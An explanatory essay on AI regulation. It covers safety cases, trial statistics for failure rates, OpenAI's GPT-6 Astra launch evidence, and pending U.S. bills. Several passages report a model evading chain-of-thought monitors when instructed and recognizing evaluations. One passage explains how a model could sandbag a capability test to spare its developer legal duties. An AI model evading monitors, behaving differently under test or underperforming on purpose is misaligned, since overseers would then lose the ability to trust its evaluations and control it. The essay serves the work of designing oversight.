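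Deployment records show how a model has behaved in ordinary use. In one respect they are better than injury reports on medical devices, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can count every use. But the developer still misses harm that happens elsewhere, such as an attack someone planned with the model's advice, and it can no longer count every use once people can download the model. A new model also has no deployment record before its release.

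Outside testing can support any of these claims, and it reduces the developer's control over which results a regulator sees. Its value depends on the evaluator's time and access, because an evaluator with a week and no view of the model's reasoning will probably find less than the developer's own staff could.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it can't help a novice make a nerve agent. That claim depends on smaller ones: that the tests covered the difficult steps, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that customers won't have tools the testers lacked. A reader can then see which of these claims lack evidence. The method's weakness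 is that the author of a safety case sets out to argue for safety. The inquiry into a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a model it judged to have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity under its own rules. This means roughly that the model can do serious damage in new ways to well-defended targets. OpenAI therefore could not claim that Astra was incapable of dangerous cyberattacks, so its safety case depended on how the model tends to behave and on the safeguards around it.

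One safeguard is to monitor the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for signs of trouble. The table gives some of the evidence from the launch post, the system card OpenAI published with the model, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Given a difficult or impossible task, Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases; the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% | The model stays within its instructions | It covers one kind of situation, and Astra may have recognized the test |
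| Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall | The model behaves better than its predecessor | The predecessor may be a low standard |
| OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning | Monitors can read the reasoning that matters | The search may have missed some |
| When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes could | Monitoring is an effective safeguard (counts against) | It shows an ability under instruction, which the model may never use unprompted |
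| Apollo ran its own tests before release | Outsiders can confirm the model's good behavior | Apollo doubted its own results |

The fall from 48 percent to zero is impressive, although OpenAI tested Sol without the safeguards it uses in its products. Like a 510(k) comparison, this result measures the new product only against an earlier one.

The result on monitoring is more worrying, because other safety claims depend on monitoring. OpenAI's safety overview says that Astra-class models could evade these monitors "under adversarial conditions". Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to the AI news publication Transformer.

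### How many clean trials are enough

A failure rate of 0 percent means little without the number of trials. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, then:

*chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ*

The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a simple approximation:

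*upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n*

If a system completes 100 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 3 percent. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

That rule is hard on good models. One that really fails once in 100,000 trials has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A regulator can allow a failure or two if it requires more trials, provided it fixes the number in advance:

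| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a model failing 1 in 100,000 times passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

Automated testing makes these numbers affordable, but it also makes it easy to run many near-copies of the same trial. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 requests, each in 100 different wordings, and the correlation between results for the same request is 0.5. A standard correction is:

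*effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (wordings − 1) × correlation)*

This gives 30,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 594 effective trials, and a bound of only about 1 in 200.

The trials also have to represent real use, which is nearly impossible to guarantee when people are trying to misuse the model, because they don't choose their requests at random. Someone who finds a wording that works will repeat it and may share it, so a safeguard that failed once in 10,000 trials could soon fail most of the time.

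### When the model recognizes the test

Even a large and varied set of trials is poor evidence if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Transformer reports that Astra's chain of thought contained references to being evaluated much more often than Sol's. The true rate may be higher, because Astra writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo concluded that this made its own tests less informative.

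The effect on the earlier calculation can be large. In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, so only the other trials count:

*upper bound = 3 ÷ (n × share of tests the model does not recognize)*

If the model recognizes 90 percent of 30,000 tests, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and if it recognizes all of them, there is no bound. An evaluator can't calculate the bound reliably, because nobody knows how many tests the model recognized without mentioning it.

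A model could also score below its ability on a test. Suppose a law places extra duties on models that correctly answer more than half of a set of difficult questions. A model that can answer 60 percent might recognize the test and answer only 40 percent, which would spare its developer those duties. The score alone wouldn't reveal this, and monitors that read the model's reasoning would catch it only if the model wrote down what it was doing.

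An evaluator could present matched tasks once as a test and once as ordinary work to see whether the model behaves differently. A large difference in scores would be a warning, but equal scores would prove little if the model recognized both versions as tests.

### Three positions on who should bear the burden

Some legislators and campaigners want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office would have required developers of advanced models to hold a license, conditional on having programs to test models before release and report harm. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked the Senate for binding, government-written standards and mandatory independent evaluation. The case for this position is that the developer creates the risk, has most of the evidence and can delay a release,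 and that some of the possible harms are irreversible.

Critics reply that nobody can prove a negative, which is a good argument against requiring proof of zero risk. Even if a thousand attempts to extract a dangerous recipe fail, the next might work. The argument is much weaker against a standard such as "below 1 in 10,000 in these conditions", which a developer can meet or miss. Unrecognized abilities are still a problem, because a new way of prompting a model can reveal one that earlier tests didn't find.

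The other serious objection is cost. In a draft statute, Dean W. Ball argues that a patchwork of state and local rules on how developers design, test and release models burdens start-ups and open-source communities in particular. A single federal rule would remove the duplication, but not the fixed cost. A $5 million assessment is 0.05 percent of a $10 billion budget and half of a $10 million one. If every developer had to pay it, the rule would protect the largest companies from competition, as class III protected the firms with approved contact lenses.

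A second position is that the government must first show danger. The developer Anthropic circulated a draft bill along these lines to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Such a rule would stop officials from delaying a model on vague suspicion.

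Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government would have to prove its case with evidence that the developer holds. In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of the people who developed the idea of private verifiers complains that oversight relies almost entirely on what developers "choose to tell us". The word "imminent" adds another difficulty. A model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths would cause an average of 100 a year, but an official might struggle to call any of them imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the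 criticism.

One compromise is to shift the burden of proof to the developer once a model crosses a threshold. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes using both general capability and tests for specific harms to decide which models belong in the stricter class. Only models above a capability threshold, or intended for high-risk uses, would go through the most expensive tests, which addresses much of the cost problem.

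The compromise is weakest for models just below the threshold. Vanschoren accepts that a model behind the leaders in general ability could still help with a cyberattack. A threshold based on test scores also rewards a developer for a low score, and a model that performed below its ability could get one without the developer trying. The compromise still seems the best of the three, provided that the regulator can apply the rules to a model below the threshold when it has specific evidence of danger.

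### Three bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, none of the three main federal proposals had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The original FRONTIER Act has been in a House committee since July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since written a revised version. Three House members, one of them a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft.

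| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in the Senate | July version in committee; revised version released | Discussion draft |
| What the developer needs before release | The government's approval | No approval, and no binding federal safety standard to meet | Compliance with the government's safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
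| Who loses if the evidence is unclear | The developer, because it has no approval | The government, if it wants to stop a model | Probably the developer on the standards; less clear when the Commerce Secretary wants to block a model that meets them |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the rule for new medical devices. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official.

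The July version of the FRONTIER Act divides the burden in a more complicated way, requiring developers to produce a lot of evidence but the government to justify suspending a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, large developers must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, and every developer the bill covers must report on each new model. The largest developers must also hire a licensed verifier, who can access unredacted records at any time. If the verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The developer can then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order".

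The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this arrangement for using private specialists and having the government step in only for imminent catastrophes. The Secretary's burden may be lighter than "imminent" suggests. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale in Anthropic's draft. Read literally, the bill requires the Secretary to show that the risk exists now, even if the harm might be years away, but a court could read "imminent" more strictly.

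Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. Internal models can also cause harm, and customers' experience provides no evidence about them. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, much longer than OpenAI took to replace Sol with Astra as its leading model, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

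### Choices within the rules

**What triggers the burden.** The July FRONTIER bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company must meet both conditions, so one that spent $8 billion on a powerful model but had almost no revenue would have only the lightest duties. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods tend to reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

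It makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence, because it can run the tests most cheaply. Which side loses when the evidence is unclear could depend on the stage. Before release, an unclear result would count against the developer. After approval, the regulator would need new evidence to suspend the model, since customers may depend on it, but would not have to prove that harm was about to happen.

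Verifiers under the July FRONTIER bill would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The chance of catastrophe they could accept would therefore fall as the possible harm grows, but rise with the model's expected benefits. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits could pass with almost a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Five such models with independent risks would together have nearly a 10 percent chance of causing at least one.

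A regulator could instead start from how often it would tolerate a disaster:

*acceptable failure rate = tolerated disasters a year ÷ (serious attempts a year × chance that a successful attempt leads to disaster)*

If a regulator would tolerate one disaster in 1,000 years, expects 1,000 serious attempts a year and thinks 1 success in 100 would lead to disaster, the acceptable success rate is 0.001 ÷ 10, or 1 in 10,000 attempts. For a disaster ten times as deadly, it might tolerate only one in 10,000 years, which would lower the acceptable rate to 1 in 100,000 and require 300,000 trials without a success. These inputs are guesses, but publishing them lets developers and critics dispute them.

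**Which evidence counts.** Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of which are narrow and many of which include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. One test suite, AILuminate, keeps some of its prompts private so that developers can't train for them. A rule on evidence could require private prompts. It could also give full credit only to tests the developer registered in advance, since a pass is much weaker evidence if the developer chose which test to report after seeing the results.

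**Who does the testing.** Government evaluators have no commercial reason to please the developer, but the government has to compete with AI companies to recruit them. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for independent monitors inside the companies. Private verifiers could grow faster, but a developer that picks and pays its verifier may not rehire a strict one. The July FRONTIER bill tries to counter this by taking away a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a good incentive to look for faults, although they might protect themselves by listing every weakness they can imagine. Having the regulator assign verifiers would address the rehiring problem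 more directly.

California's current law requires developers to follow their own published safety rules, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general suspecting a violation. Developers could give the regulator every result, including failures and abandoned tests, but publish only the totals and methods, since a public list of successful attacks would help attackers.

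The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, because developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and CAISI can evaluate 20. Developers could then release ten models a year without a finished evaluation. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, the queue would grow by ten models a year, and safe models would be delayed too. The FDA avoided granting Harrison.ai's petition by default by answering 19 days early, but it had only one petition to consider. A third option is to let developers release a model to a limited group of customers until the regulator decides.

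Under the July FRONTIER bill, a final order against a model expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Developers would not need permission to sell a model, so they would have nothing to renew, but they would have to publish a new report for major changes, such as releasing a model for download. If a system did require approval, that approval should also expire, because attackers keep learning and the tests that supported it become outdated.

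### One claim, from filing to suspension

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a developer does not dispute that its model has enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It claims that when it runs the model on its own servers with filters on, fewer than 1 in 10,000 serious attempts to get such help will succeed.

| Choice | Setting in this example |
|---|---|
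| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or specific evidence of dangerous biological ability |
| Burden | The developer produces the evidence and loses if it is unclear |
| Standard | 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Evidence | 47,500 registered trials with at most one success, plus 500 hours of attempts by human experts |
| Tester | A verifier that the regulator assigns and the developer pays for through a common fund |
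| Disclosure | All results to the regulator; totals and methods to the public |
| Silence | After 60 days, vetted laboratories may use the model; general release still needs approval |
| Lapse | After 12 months, after any major change to the model, its tools or its filters, or after two confirmed successes by real users |

The verifier writes trials that differ in method as well as wording, and sends them through ordinary customer accounts so they are hard to distinguish from real use. The filters are programs separate from the model, so the claim also depends less on the model's own good behavior. The experts look for a general bypass, a single trick that defeats the filters on most requests. If they found one, the trial results would no longer support the developer's claim, because attackers could share the trick.

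If one trial succeeds and the experts find no general bypass, the developer has met the standard and can release the model. With two successes, the developer would fail to meet the standard, and the model would stay with the vetted laboratories. The developer could then improve the filters and register a new set of trials, but it could not repeat the old ones until it got a better result.

Four months after release, the developer confirms that two users have got past the filters. If the filters failed once in every 10,000 attempts and users made the expected 1,000 serious attempts a year, the chance of two or more successes in the whole year would be about 0.5 percent. Either the filters are worse than the trials suggested or far more people are trying to get past them. The approval lapses automatically, and the regulator does not have to show that either user planned an attack. General access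 stops until the developer passes a new set of trials, but the vetted laboratories keep using the model. These rules do not cover a stolen copy, which would run without the filters.
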